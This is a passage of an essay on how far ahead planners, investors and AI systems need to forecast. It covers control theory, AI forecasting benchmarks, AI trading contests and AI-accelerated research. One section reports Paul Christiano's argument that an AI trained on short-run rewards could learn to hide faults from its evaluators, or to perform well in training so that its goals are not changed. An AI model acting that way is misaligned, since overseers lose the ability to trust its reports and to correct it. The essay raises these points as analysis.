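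She therefore needs to know how long each signal will last. If a fraction $\varphi$ of a signal disappears each day, she should multiply its usual weight by

$$\frac{1}{1+c\varphi},$$

where $c$ rises with trading costs. A signal that fades quickly loses most of its weight, because the investor would have to pay to get out of the position soon after paying to get in.

Gârleanu and Heje Pedersen tested a trading strategy that looks ahead more than one period, using data on 15 commodity futures from 1996 to 2009. They predicted returns from price changes over the past five days, the past year and the past five years. These signals lost half their strength in 2.4, 206 and 700 days, respectively. After costs, the strategy's ratio of return to risk was about 20 percent higher than the best ratio achieved by considering only one period at a time. They estimated the signals' strength from the same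 years in which they measured the results, so the 20 percent illustrates the benefit of looking ahead, but investors could not have counted on it.

Their formulas also show how the answer depends on the investor's size. The table applies their estimates to three investors who are about as cautious as a Kelly bettor.

| Investor's wealth | Part of the gap to the target closed each day | Weight left on the five-day signal | Weight left on the one-year signal | Weight left on the five-year signal |
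|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 36% | 69% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| $1 billion | 4% | 15% | 93% | 98% |
| $100 billion | 0.4% | 2% | 57% | 82% |

An investor with $10 million can make good use of a forecast for the next few days. If she compounds that to $100 billion, the same forecast becomes nearly worthless to her in these markets, and she needs forecasts for the next year or more. The square-root law of market impact would change these numbers, since costs would grow more slowly with trade size, but large investors would still have to favour signals that last.

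### Plan, act once, plan again

Engineers face a similar problem when they steer a robot or cool a data centre, and they often solve it with receding-horizon control, also called model predictive control. The controller forecasts the next few steps and works out the best actions for all of them, but carries out only the first. It then measures the system's new state and makes a new plan.

In *The Power of Predictions in Online Control*, Yu, Shi and colleagues (2020) studied how many steps ahead a controller needs to forecast when the next state is a linear function of the current state, the controller's action and an outside disturbance. They compared the controller's performance with that of a planner who knows every disturbance from the start, and found that the benefit of each additional step of foresight shrinks exponentially.

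A boat that gusts of wind keep pushing off course makes a simple example. Let $x_t$ be its distance from the course, $u_t$ the steering correction and $w_t$ the push from the gust, so that

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t + w_t,$$

and let each step cost $x_t^2 + u_t^2$, which penalises both being off course and steering hard. Write $Px^2$ for the long-run cost of starting $x$ off course and steering as well as possible from then on, apart from the cost of the gusts themselves. Then $P$ has to satisfy $P = 1 + P/(1+P)$, which gives $P = 1.618$. The best controller removes $P/(1+P)$, or 61.8 percent, of any error at each step, leaving 38.2 percent. Its full rule is

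$$u_t = -0.618\,(x_t + w_t + 0.382\,w_{t+1} + 0.146\,w_{t+2} + \dots).$$

The weight on a gust $k$ steps ahead is $0.382^k$ times the weight on the gust about to strike, so a gust five steps ahead gets only 0.8 percent of that weight. The controller can almost ignore such a gust because it will have several more chances to prepare, and preparing now would mean sailing off course until the gust arrives.

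If the gusts are independent, with mean zero and variance one, the average penalty per step depends on how many gusts the controller can foresee.

| Gusts foreseen | Average cost per step | Part of the avoidable cost removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.618 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.618 | 85.4% |
| 2 | 0.472 | 97.9% |
| 3 | 0.451 | 99.7% |
| All | 0.447 | 100% |

A controller on a voyage ten times as long needs to foresee only about 1.2 more gusts to keep the total extra cost below the same fixed amount. Yu and colleagues show that the required foresight grows just as slowly if an adversary chooses the gusts to do as much harm as possible.

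The horizon does depend on how heavily the controller is penalized for acting. If the penalty on steering is a hundred times larger, the controller removes only 9.5 percent of an error at each step, and the weight on a future gust falls below 1 percent only when the gust is 47 steps away. For the same reason, a supertanker's pilot has to look much further ahead than a canoeist, and a $100 billion investor further ahead than a small one.

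Yu and colleagues assumed linear systems and exact forecasts, and later work has relaxed both assumptions. *Online Tracking with Predictions for Nonlinear Systems with Koopman Linear Embedding* (Pai, Shang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the performance lost to limited foresight also falls exponentially as the forecast horizon lengthens in nonlinear systems that become linear when described with additional variables. Its controller works from records of the system's past behaviour, so it does not need the system's equations. *Regret of $H_\infty$ Preview Controllers* (2026) reports that the loss also falls rapidly for controllers designed for the worst case.

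Forecast errors limit the benefit of a longer horizon. In the experiments of *Empirical Study of Dynamic Regret in Online Model Predictive Control* (2025), the controller's error fell exponentially as the horizon grew if the forecasts were exact, but levelled off after an initial fall if they were not. Frequent replanning can make a controller more tolerant of bad forecasts. *Safe Receding Horizon Mixed-Integer Differentiable Predictive Control for Degradation-Aware Battery Dispatch* (2026) tests a controller that decides when to charge and discharge a battery. Adding random errors of up to 30 percent to its forecasts of sunshine and electricity demand raised its excess cost by only 3.75 percent, because it measured the battery's actual charge at every step and corrected its plan. Those errors averaged zero, so the result may not hold for a forecaster who always expects too much sunshine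 and repeats that mistake in every plan.

### Where short plans fail

The boat's controller needs little foresight because its errors have immediate effects and it can undo most of them at the next step. In many important decisions, errors take longer to show up or are harder to undo.

Suppose an orchard costs $1 million a year for ten years and then sells for $30 million. A planner who looks five years ahead sees $5 million in costs and no income, so she does not plant. She reaches the same conclusion every year and never plants, even if her five-year forecasts are perfect, because the sale is always ten years away.

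Replanning also helps little after an irreversible choice. Someone who builds a house on a flood plain can't move it when she gets a better forecast the next year, so she needs to know the risk of flooding over the house's whole life before she builds.

In other cases, the right first step makes things worse in the short run. A chess player who looks one move ahead and counts the pieces will never give up her queen, even when doing so forces checkmate three moves later. A company may have to lose money for years to bring down the cost of a new product, and if it planned only one quarter ahead, it would stop.

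### Knowing what a position is worth

The orchard planner could keep her five-year horizon if she knew what a half-grown orchard was worth. After five more years and another $5 million in costs, the orchard will be worth $30 million, so at the halfway point it is worth $25 million (ignoring interest). Her five-year plan would then show $5 million in costs and an asset worth $25 million, so she would plant.

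A value function is a score for an intermediate state that sums up what it is worth in the long run. If $r$ is the immediate reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $s'$ is the state that follows, the value function $V$ satisfies

$$V(s) = \max_a \; \mathbb{E}\left[\,r(s,a) + V(s')\,\right].$$

Anyone who knows $V$ exactly needs to look only one step ahead, because $V(s')$ already accounts for everything after that. In the boat example, the value function is the long-run cost $Px^2$ plus a constant. If the controller adds $Px^2$ to the end of its plan, even a one-step plan makes the best possible use of its forecast, provided the gusts are independent and average zero. Pai and colleagues' controller has no carefully designed end-of-plan cost like this, so it needs a sufficiently long horizon just to keep the system stable.

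A chess program that scores moves well can play strongly without looking ahead. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind trained a neural network on 10 million games to predict the score that Stockfish, a leading chess program, would give each move. The network played the move with the highest predicted score, without examining any replies, and reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against humans, which is grandmaster level. It was weaker at finishing won games, because nearly every move then scored as an almost certain win and it could play on without making progress. The researchers therefore let Stockfish choose when several moves scored that high.

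This network still depended on foresight, because Stockfish had calculated the scores by searching many moves ahead. Training stored the results of that search in a form the network could use instantly. A computer can produce as many of these scores as needed for chess, but a company deciding whether to build a factory abroad has no program that has simulated the decision many times.

In markets, a short forecast horizon can be enough, largely because investors can measure their results in money. A logarithmic investor's value function is the logarithm of her wealth plus a term that her portfolio does not affect, so at the end of each day she needs to know only how much money she has. Prices make this possible because a share's price reflects what other people expect the company to earn over decades. A trader who buys the share in the morning and sells it in the afternoon can rely on their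 forecast and needs to predict only how it will change by the afternoon.

Market prices are less helpful to someone with a very large holding, because selling it would push the price down and bring in less than the quoted price implies. They are also less helpful to someone who values things that have no market price, such as a government's reputation or an ally's trust.

### An AI advisor and an AI chief executive

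Barak and Edelman argued in 2022 that these limits would also apply to AI. In their account, a more sophisticated forecaster does much better than a simple one at moderate horizons. Further ahead, chaos and the reactions of large numbers of people make events so unpredictable that neither does better than a rule of thumb. Greater intelligence therefore helps most in work such as engineering, where others can judge the result on its own merits.

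Barak and Edelman imagine a contest between two companies, one led by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisors, and the other run entirely by AI. An AI advisor might recommend selling a product at a loss and explain that this would increase market share. An AI chief executive might instead follow a strategy that is too complicated for anyone to explain and would work only if the company stuck with it for years. They doubt that such strategies would help much in an unpredictable world, or that a sensible board would follow one blindly. They expect the AI chief executive to have at most a small advantage over the human one.

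In this example, market share is a value function: the company can use it to judge whether its position has improved without forecasting profits ten years ahead. Barak and Edelman also note that a great executive's intuition is often about which measures matter most, such as preferring growth to profit for a time. That choice is a long-range judgement, and if the executive gets it wrong, excellent short-range advice will only help the company pursue the wrong goal faster.

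Barak and Edelman cite Swedish men's scores on army entrance tests. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, and mayors about 0.6, compared with 1.2 for doctors. Yet the executives earned three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information were the key to leading a large organisation, its leaders would come from the top 0.1 percent of scorers.

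The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied that he partly agreed. He thought AI's advantage would probably be greatest in short, well-defined decisions, and he too doubted stories in which an AI outwits humanity with an incomprehensibly clever plan. But he considered the Swedish data the weakest part of the argument. He argued that executives also need experience and abilities that the tests measure poorly, that companies do not always choose the best candidate, and that if leaders are both unusually clever and very highly paid, this is, if anything, a sign that ability matters. These objections seem right. The scores show that other things matter besides test performance, but they provide little evidence about how well a mind far outside the human range would plan.

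Christiano's main objection was that AI systems could acquire long-term goals even if nobody wanted them for long-term planning. Suppose a company rewards an AI for software that gets good results in its first hour of use. The AI might learn to hide faults from whoever is measuring. If the company discovers this months later and penalises it, training may produce either an honest AI or one that avoids being caught no matter how late anyone checks. Christiano put the chance of serious trouble from this problem at roughly 40 percent. He put it at roughly 25 percent for a second problem, in which an AI that already has a long-term goal performs well in training to prevent that goal from being changed. Even if Barak and Edelman are right that foresight has diminishing returns, that would not answer this objection, because an AI with only ordinary skill at long-range planning could do harm with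 its short-range abilities.

He also pointed out that language models learn by predicting the next word but come to understand a good deal about how the world changes over long periods. Training a system on short-range predictions therefore does not necessarily limit it to short-range understanding.

### Long tasks and long forecasts

Barak and Edelman gave a technical reason to expect slow progress on long tasks. If an AI learns only from the final result, and every step carries some risk of a fatal mistake, it rarely gets far enough to learn anything. With a 5 percent risk per step, 36 percent of attempts survive 20 steps, but only 0.6 percent survive 100.

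AI systems have overcome this obstacle faster than the argument suggests. In March 2025, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* that the best model could complete about half of the tasks, mostly in software, that take skilled people around 50 minutes. This task length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace it would reach nearly seven hours by the end of 2026, and actual progress has been faster. An AI that can notice and fix its own mistakes does not have a fixed chance of ruining the task at every step.

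But a long task does not necessarily require a long forecast. A programmer who works for a week can run tests every few minutes to see whether the program is improving. Barak and Edelman classed writing software to a specification as a short-term goal from the start. METR's results therefore count against their doubts about training, but leave open whether superior intelligence helps much with a ten-year strategy.

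Running a business is a closer test. In 2025 Anthropic let one of its models manage a small shop in its office for about a month. The model lost money, partly because customers talked it into discounts and it sold some goods for less than they cost. A good shopkeeper avoids those mistakes without long-range foresight, so the experiment is better evidence about the model's judgement at the time than about the limits of planning.

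Weather forecasting provides the clearest evidence for diminishing returns. AI has transformed the field, but the meteorologist Cliff Mass estimates that it has extended the range of useful forecasts by only about one day. A company's future may be more predictable than the weather in some ways and less in others, and nobody has yet had time to measure how an AI's advantage in business strategy changes over ten years.

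### Investors who looked years ahead

Some investors have done extremely well from long-range judgement. Warren Buffett is the best-known example. From 1965 to 2024, shares in his company, Berkshire Hathaway, gained an average of 19.9 percent a year, compared with 10.4 percent for the S&P 500 including dividends. At those rates, $100 grew to about $5.5 million in Berkshire and about $39,000 in the index.

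Buffett looked for businesses whose advantages would last, rather than trying to predict the detailed course of events. In the late 1980s, for instance, he judged that people would go on buying Coca-Cola for decades. Like the prediction that summer will be warmer than winter, this forecast concerned something that changes slowly. He made few large decisions compared with Medallion's millions of trades, so luck is harder to rule out, though sixty years of results make it an unlikely explanation for most of his success.

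A more recent hedge fund, Situational Awareness, relied on a forecast of rapid change. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, started it after arguing in a 2024 essay that AI could plausibly do the work of AI researchers by 2027. The fund gained 47 percent after fees in the first half of 2025. It was also the leveraged fund whose losses in July 2026 contributed to Jane Street's losses.

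A short-term fall in price can ruin an investor who has borrowed, even if her long-range forecast is right. Suppose she knows for certain that a share will triple in five years, and its price meanwhile moves at random with a daily volatility of 3 percent. If she borrows two dollars for every dollar of her own, she loses all her own money if the price falls a third below what she paid. The chance of that happening within the five years is about one in three. If she borrows one dollar for every dollar of her own, the chance of ruin is about 11 percent, and if she borrows nothing, it is zero.

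Berkshire's annual return was about half of what Medallion's investors received after fees, but its strategy could absorb far more money than the $15 billion or less in Medallion. Berkshire has paid no dividend since 1967 and has reinvested its profits, and its market value passed $1 trillion in 2024. But Buffett told shareholders early that year that Berkshire had become too large for spectacular results, because few companies were big enough to make a difference to it.

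## What short-range advice from an AI could win for its user

An AI advisor can make money for its user in a market only if its forecasts are more accurate than those implied by the prices. Researchers have looked for such an edge by scoring AI systems' predictions against those of experts and markets, and by giving the systems money to trade with.

### Forecasts compared with experts and with prices

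ForecastBench is a continuing test that compares AI systems' probability estimates for future events with those of superforecasters, people who have done exceptionally well in forecasting tournaments. Half of the questions concern data series such as share prices, and the other half come from prediction sites such as Polymarket, where people bet on events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. In *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the institute had expected this to happen around November.

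The human forecasts all date from a single round in July 2024. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects to comparing these old forecasts with those of AI systems that keep improving. Metaculus, a forecasting website, avoided this problem in early 2026 by having people and AI systems answer the same 99 questions. A team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 1.25 points (95 percent confidence interval −2.37 to 4.87). The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

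On yes-or-no questions, this score is roughly 100 times the average logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities the two teams gave to the actual outcome. It therefore measures how fast one team would take the other's money if both bet by Kelly's rule. The professionals' lead on these questions fell from 14.8 points in 2025 to 2.5 in 2026. With such bets, the ratio of their wealth to the AI team's would have grown by about 16 percent per question in 2025 and about 2.5 percent in 2026.

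Advice that only matches an expert's accuracy will not make its user rich, because a bettor profits only by being more accurate than the market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 ForecastBench entries with the market price on the day their forecasts were due. It found that 442 were significantly less accurate than the price, and that none was significantly more accurate after a correction for the number of tests.

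One of Cassi's entries came closest. Its Brier score, the average squared error of its probabilities, was 0.022 better than the market's, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.0055 to 0.0403. This would count as significant if Dominus had tested only that entry. If Cassi's probabilities are well calibrated, they typically differ from the price by $\sqrt{0.022}$, or about 15 percentage points. A contract trading at 50 cents would then be worth 65 cents, an edge of 30 cents on the dollar, which is twenty times Medallion's. An edge that large suggests luck or weak opposition. Manifold, which supplies some of the prices, uses play money, and Metaculus collects forecasts without any trading, so nobody could have turned all of this edge into money.

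Much of the AI systems' accuracy also comes from the market price, because ForecastBench gives entrants a recent price for each market question. On an index where always answering 50 percent scores 50, the benchmark's own test models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, while copying the price would have scored 70.9.

### AI systems that trade for themselves

Trading contests are a harder test, since the trader has to cover costs and decide how much to bet. In Alpha Arena, six models traded cryptocurrencies for just over two weeks in autumn 2025, according to Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* lists their final balances. In *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), six models bet on events through the American exchange Kalshi. HKU Business School's *Testing AI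 in the Real World* (2026) describes ten models trading mainly currencies at live prices. For *KellyBench*, Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026) replayed the 2023–24 English Premier League football season and asked models to grow their money by betting on it.

| Test | Size | Costs counted | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena (ForkLog) | 6 models, $10,000 each, about two weeks | Actual trading costs | −59% to +22% |
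| Zhang and colleagues | 6 models, $10,000 each, 57 days | Fees and spreads | −31% to −16% |
| HKU Business School | 10 models, $100,000 each, six weeks | Not reported | −15% to +10% |
| Grady and colleagues | 25 simulated seasons | Bookmakers' margin of 5.3% | Best model averaged −8% |

All six models lost money on Kalshi in both the first 34 days and the last 23, so luck is an unlikely explanation. They made 2,916 trades and lost an average of $4.93 per trade. Spreads there are often 2 to 5 cents, so a model that bought a contract at 50 cents might be able to sell it right away only at 48, a 4 percent loss before its forecast could matter. The same models lost only about 1 percent on Polymarket, where they could choose from every market on the exchange, but one of them made no trades there and another made 18.

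The profits in the table are consistent with luck. Ten traders with no skill and annual volatility of about 24 percent would typically be as far apart after six weeks as HKU's ten models were. Alpha Arena's two profitable models, Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek, were each down about 40 percent after the following season, according to Aigazine.

None of these tests could have detected an edge as small as Medallion's. Distinguishing an edge of 1.5 cents on the dollar from zero at two standard deviations takes about 18,000 independent bets. In all 25 of Grady and colleagues' runs, the models bet on the same 380 football matches, so extra runs add little information about how well the models predict football. The bookmakers' margin also puts a bettor about 5 cents behind on every dollar, and only three of the 25 runs made a profit.

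In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) had far more data, from two trading platforms they built. On the first, 3,505 AI agents traded users' real money in 12 speculative cryptocurrencies for three weeks and paid 2.3 percent on every trade. Only 16 percent of the agents finished with a profit. On the second, which opened in June 2026, several hundred agents traded mostly simulated money at live prices. By late July they had lost $217,000, and would still have lost $148,000 if trading had been free.

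These agents also sized their bets badly. Their typical leverage was five to one whether prices were calm or volatile, although Kelly's formula cuts a position to a quarter when volatility doubles and expected return stays the same. More encouragingly, positions held for at least a day typically gained 0.23 percent, while those held for under an hour lost 0.15 percent.

Public tests probably understate what AI can do, because they mostly used general-purpose models with simple tools, and developers have since released stronger models. *When Agents Trade* (2025) found in two months of live trading that the software built around a model affected results more than the choice of model, so a specialist firm might do much better with the same model. The AI agent in *Autonomous Market Intelligence* earned statistically significant returns. Anyone whose AI trades profitably also has a good reason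 not to disclose it. Still, there is no public record of a general-purpose AI advisor beating a real market by a reliable margin after costs.

### What a person loses by carrying out each trade

Suppose an advisor does have an edge equal to Medallion's reported information coefficient of 0.015, and recommends 20 independent trades a day. If its user needs two minutes to place each, she spends 40 minutes a day and makes about 5,000 trades a year. Her information ratio before costs is about 1.1, as in the earlier example. She would lose money in about one year in seven, which most professional investors would happily accept. An automated trader can do far better with a smaller edge. Virtu's daily results were as steady as if it had made 140,000 independent bets a day with an information coefficient of 0.008. That would be about 35 million bets a year and an information ratio of about 48, or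 45 times hers, with roughly half the edge on each bet.

Trading costs could easily cancel her gains. For a share with a daily volatility of 2 percent, her advisor's forecast is worth about 0.03 percent a day. If the share costs $10 and has a one-cent spread, buying and then selling it costs 0.1 percent, so she loses money even on a correct forecast. For a $200 share with the same spread, the cost is only 0.005 percent, and she keeps most of the gain.

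She also acts late. If an edge halves every minute, a five-minute delay leaves her with 3 percent of it. If it halves over a trading day, the same delay leaves her with about 99 percent. The table compares how long she has to act with how much she can gain. Its last two rows assume a much better forecaster, with an information coefficient of 0.05, and a share that trades $1 billion a day.

| Source of profit | Time to act | Profit per decision |
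|---|---|---|
| Winning a speed race in London | Microseconds | About £2 |
| Virtu's average trade | Seconds or less | About $0.50 |
| One-day share forecast | Minutes to hours | Up to $525 |
| 25-day share forecast | Days | Up to $66,000 |

At $30 an hour, one minute of a person's attention costs as much as Virtu earned on an average trade. Advice is therefore useful mainly for edges that last hours or longer and are worth many dollars each. Investors may take weeks to absorb a complicated company report, and a contract on next month's inflation figure stays open until the figure comes out. The professional gambler Bill Benter found a suitable market in Hong Kong horse racing, where bettors have time to study each race. Grady and colleagues describe how he combined a computer model's probabilities with those implied by the public's bets, staked less than the Kelly amount, and limited his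 bets because his money moved the odds.

A user who second-guesses her AI advisor loses more. If she skips half of its recommendations at random, her information ratio falls from 1.1 to 0.75. If she follows nine out of ten but bets against the tenth, she loses a fifth of her average edge. She is likely to reject the advice that surprises her, which is the worst advice to reject because market prices already reflect forecasts that everyone finds obvious.

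She could avoid all these losses by letting the system trade for her, but then she would no longer be using it as an advisor.

### When rivals have the same advisor

If a company sells the same advisor to many people, they compete for the same profit. Suppose $n$ traders all have the 0.1 percent edge in the share with $1 billion of daily volume, and each chooses the order that is best for her given the others' orders. All of them pay the market impact of their combined trading. The square-root law then implies that impact uses up a fraction $2n/(2n+1)$ of the edge, and each trader's expected profit is

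$$\frac{4n}{(2n+1)^3}\,\frac{Va^3}{Y^2\sigma^2}.$$

| Traders with the same forecast | Combined order | Profit for each | Combined profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.6 million | $525 | $525 |
| 2 | $2.3 million | $227 | $454 |
| 10 | $3.2 million | $15 | $153 |
| 100 | $3.5 million | $0.17 | $17 |

With a hundred users, the advisor's forecast is as accurate as before and practically worthless to each of them.

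If ten traders agreed to split the order that would be best for one trader acting alone, each would make $52.50 instead of $15. But any one of them could then raise her profit to about $174 by trading more while the other nine kept to the agreement. Such an agreement lasts only if something deters cheating or keeps the traders from noticing that cheating would be profitable.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found that simple learning algorithms can sustain collusion without communicating. In their simulations, several AI traders know an asset's true value and repeatedly decide how much to trade. Each uses Q-learning, a method that estimates how profitable each action is in each situation, updates those estimates from results, and increasingly chooses the action with the highest estimate. The traders learned to trade less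 than they would under competition, and earned more as a result.

The algorithms came to collude in two ways. When there was little random trading and prices responded weakly to an asset's true value, they learned to punish cheating. An unusual price movement set off a period of aggressive trading that reduced everyone's profit, which made cheating unprofitable. In noisier markets, the algorithms learned badly. Aggressive strategies have more variable payoffs, and an algorithm that had bad luck with one dropped it and never discovered that it worked. All the traders therefore became too cautious, which happened to be profitable for them as a group. Dou and colleagues attribute this second kind of collusion to "artificial stupidity".

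Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because it implies a secret agreement, and the Wharton paper rules out any agreement or intent. The objection matters legally because competition law generally requires an agreement (*Who Leads and Who Collects*, 2026), but it makes no difference to the traders' profits or to the people who pay for them.

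It is more doubtful that such profits would last in a real market. All the simulated traders used the same algorithm with the same settings, and a trader with a better one could make the others' strategies unprofitable. Dou and colleagues argue that nobody would want to start a race for better algorithms, because it would leave everyone with minimal profits, but high-frequency trading firms started such a race over speed. *Who Leads and Who Collects* points out that collusion also becomes harder with more firms, both in theory and in laboratory experiments.

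There is better evidence that AI traders take similar positions. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each response explained by the gap between price and true value. The remaining behaviour was still correlated across models, and more strongly among more capable ones. The correlation did not differ significantly between pairs of models from the same company and pairs from different companies. Seven models form only 21 pairs, many of which share a model, so the link with capability needs a larger test. Because of the correlation, a user who consults many models learns much less than they would from the same number of independent opinions. Averaging the responses of even a very large number of models would remove only about half of the variance in the behaviour that the price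 gap doesn't explain.

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites an even stronger case, in which ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were worth about 1.4 independent ones. By the earlier formula for correlated bets, that implies an average correlation of about 0.68. On Barton and colleagues' first platform, 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents bought the same cryptocurrency within one hour. These agents all ran on one model, but the surrounding software can also lead traders to make the same trades. On the second platform, agents saw a list of the three fastest-rising assets, and they bought the third-ranked asset 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was not on the list.

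In Ross and colleagues' simulated market, similar traders kept prices close to true values when their information was accurate, which left less profit for any of them. When every trader read the same false commentary claiming that the asset's estimated value was 25 to 30 percent too high, pricing errors grew to five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. An advisor whose analysis differed from theirs would be valuable then, if its user could stay solvent until prices recovered.

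### What trading profits can buy

Suppose an advisor somehow made its user as successful as the best trading firms. Medallion earns about $6.6 billion a year on average, and Jane Street's record trading revenue in 2025 was $39.6 billion, before salaries and other costs. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent about $90 billion in 2025 on data centres and other long-lived assets. The US federal government spends about $7 trillion a year, so Medallion's average annual profit would cover about eight hours of federal spending.

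A trading firm could buy a minority stake in a leading AI company, as Jane Street did with Anthropic. The stake would give it a share of the profits but little control. Renaissance's owners would need many funds like Medallion to outspend a large AI developer every year, and about a thousand to outspend a large government.

Money can buy more influence where others spend little. Robert Mercer and Jim Simons each gave more than $20 million in the 2016 American elections, Mercer to Republicans and Simons to Democrats. The federal elections that year cost about $6.5 billion, so each man supplied less than half a percent of the total. But Mercer had also put money into Breitbart News, a right-wing website, and Cambridge Analytica, a political data company. In August 2016, Donald Trump made Breitbart's chairman, Steve Bannon, head of his campaign. He also promoted Kellyanne Conway, who had run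 a political group that Mercer funded, to campaign manager.

Trump won by about 78,000 votes across three states. In an election that close, many things could have changed the result, and nobody can isolate the effect of Mercer's money. But the money clearly helped people Mercer supported reach powerful positions, which is a large return on tens of millions of dollars.

Mercer's money did not give him power over the government or even secure his position at his own firm. In late 2017, after criticism of his politics from inside and outside Renaissance, he announced that he would step down as co-chief executive. The IRS continued its dispute with Renaissance's executives throughout Trump's first term. Meanwhile, Simons, whose fortune came from the same fund, was donating to Democrats.

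### Small gains with no market to push against

A trader's own orders move prices against her, which limits her profit. Gains from improving a product or a manufacturing process have no such built-in limit. If an engineer finds a way to train AI models with 1 percent less computing, the saving applies to every training run the company does and grows with the size of the run.

Gains like this could compound in product testing. Suppose an online shop tests 500 ideas a year, one in ten works, and each success raises sales by 1 percent. After a year of 50 successes, sales are up 64 percent. An advisor that raises the success rate from 10 to 11 percent adds five successes a year. Over ten years, those 50 extra successes would leave sales 64 percent higher than they would have been without the advisor.

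The shop has to be very large to measure such small gains. If 5 percent of visitors buy something, reliably detecting a 1 percent increase in purchases takes about three million visitors for each version. A large company can run many such tests, while a small one cannot tell its good ideas from its bad ones. Size is therefore an advantage here, although it hurts a trader. Even in a large shop, about 11 of the 450 useless ideas would appear to help by chance at the usual threshold for significance.

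An AI can already make a simulated business grow quickly. 金融界's *AI老板500天模拟经营* (2026) reports on CEO-Bench, a Princeton test in which a model runs a start-up for 500 days. Most models ended with less than the $1 million they started with. In the best run, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 finished with $47 million, which equals growth of about 5.5 percent a week. It made decisions about prices, budgets and products once a week, so a person would have had time to carry them out on its advice. But Fable 5 completed only two runs. The simulated customers also behaved as the designers had programmed them to, and in a real market competitors would have copied what worked.

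Small gains might compound furthest in AI research, because better AI can help researchers build still better AI. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an "automated research intern". Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. These systems do much more than advise, since they write code and run experiments. Researchers often run several at once, which removes much of the delay that limits a person acting on advice.

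Automating many tasks may speed up research less than one would expect. If a laboratory's research tasks all took equal time and AI agents did half of them instantly, researchers would get through twice as much work. But if half of a project's time previously went to waiting for computers to finish experiments, the project would move only about 1.33 times as fast. As agents get better at the other steps, the slowest step increasingly determines the pace.

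Whether the gains compound depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. Suppose the first round of AI assistance makes research 10 percent faster, and each later round adds 80 percent as much as the one before. The increases then add up to

$$\frac{10\%}{1-0.8} = 50\%$$

and go no further. If each round adds as much as the last, research keeps getting faster without limit, and if each adds more, progress accelerates sharply. A chart from OpenAI, which Help Net Security reproduces, has every category of research activity increasing since the start of 2026. That is compatible with all three possibilities, because more activity does not necessarily mean faster progress.

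There is nevertheless a strong case that the gains have a higher ceiling than in trading. A discovery keeps its value when its owner uses it more, and researchers can often find out within hours whether a change to a program works. They can also reinvest the gains in further research, whereas Medallion had to return most of its profits to its owners. But the easiest discoveries come first, experiments need scarce computers, and ideas spread through publications, products and employees who change jobs.

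Other people may also intervene. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded to the acceleration by calling for a voluntary slowdown by AI companies and mandatory safety rules.

Even very fast progress gives a company little power over rivals that progress equally fast. A laboratory whose research runs 10 percent faster than a competitor's will be only about half a year ahead after five years, unless being ahead speeds up its research further.
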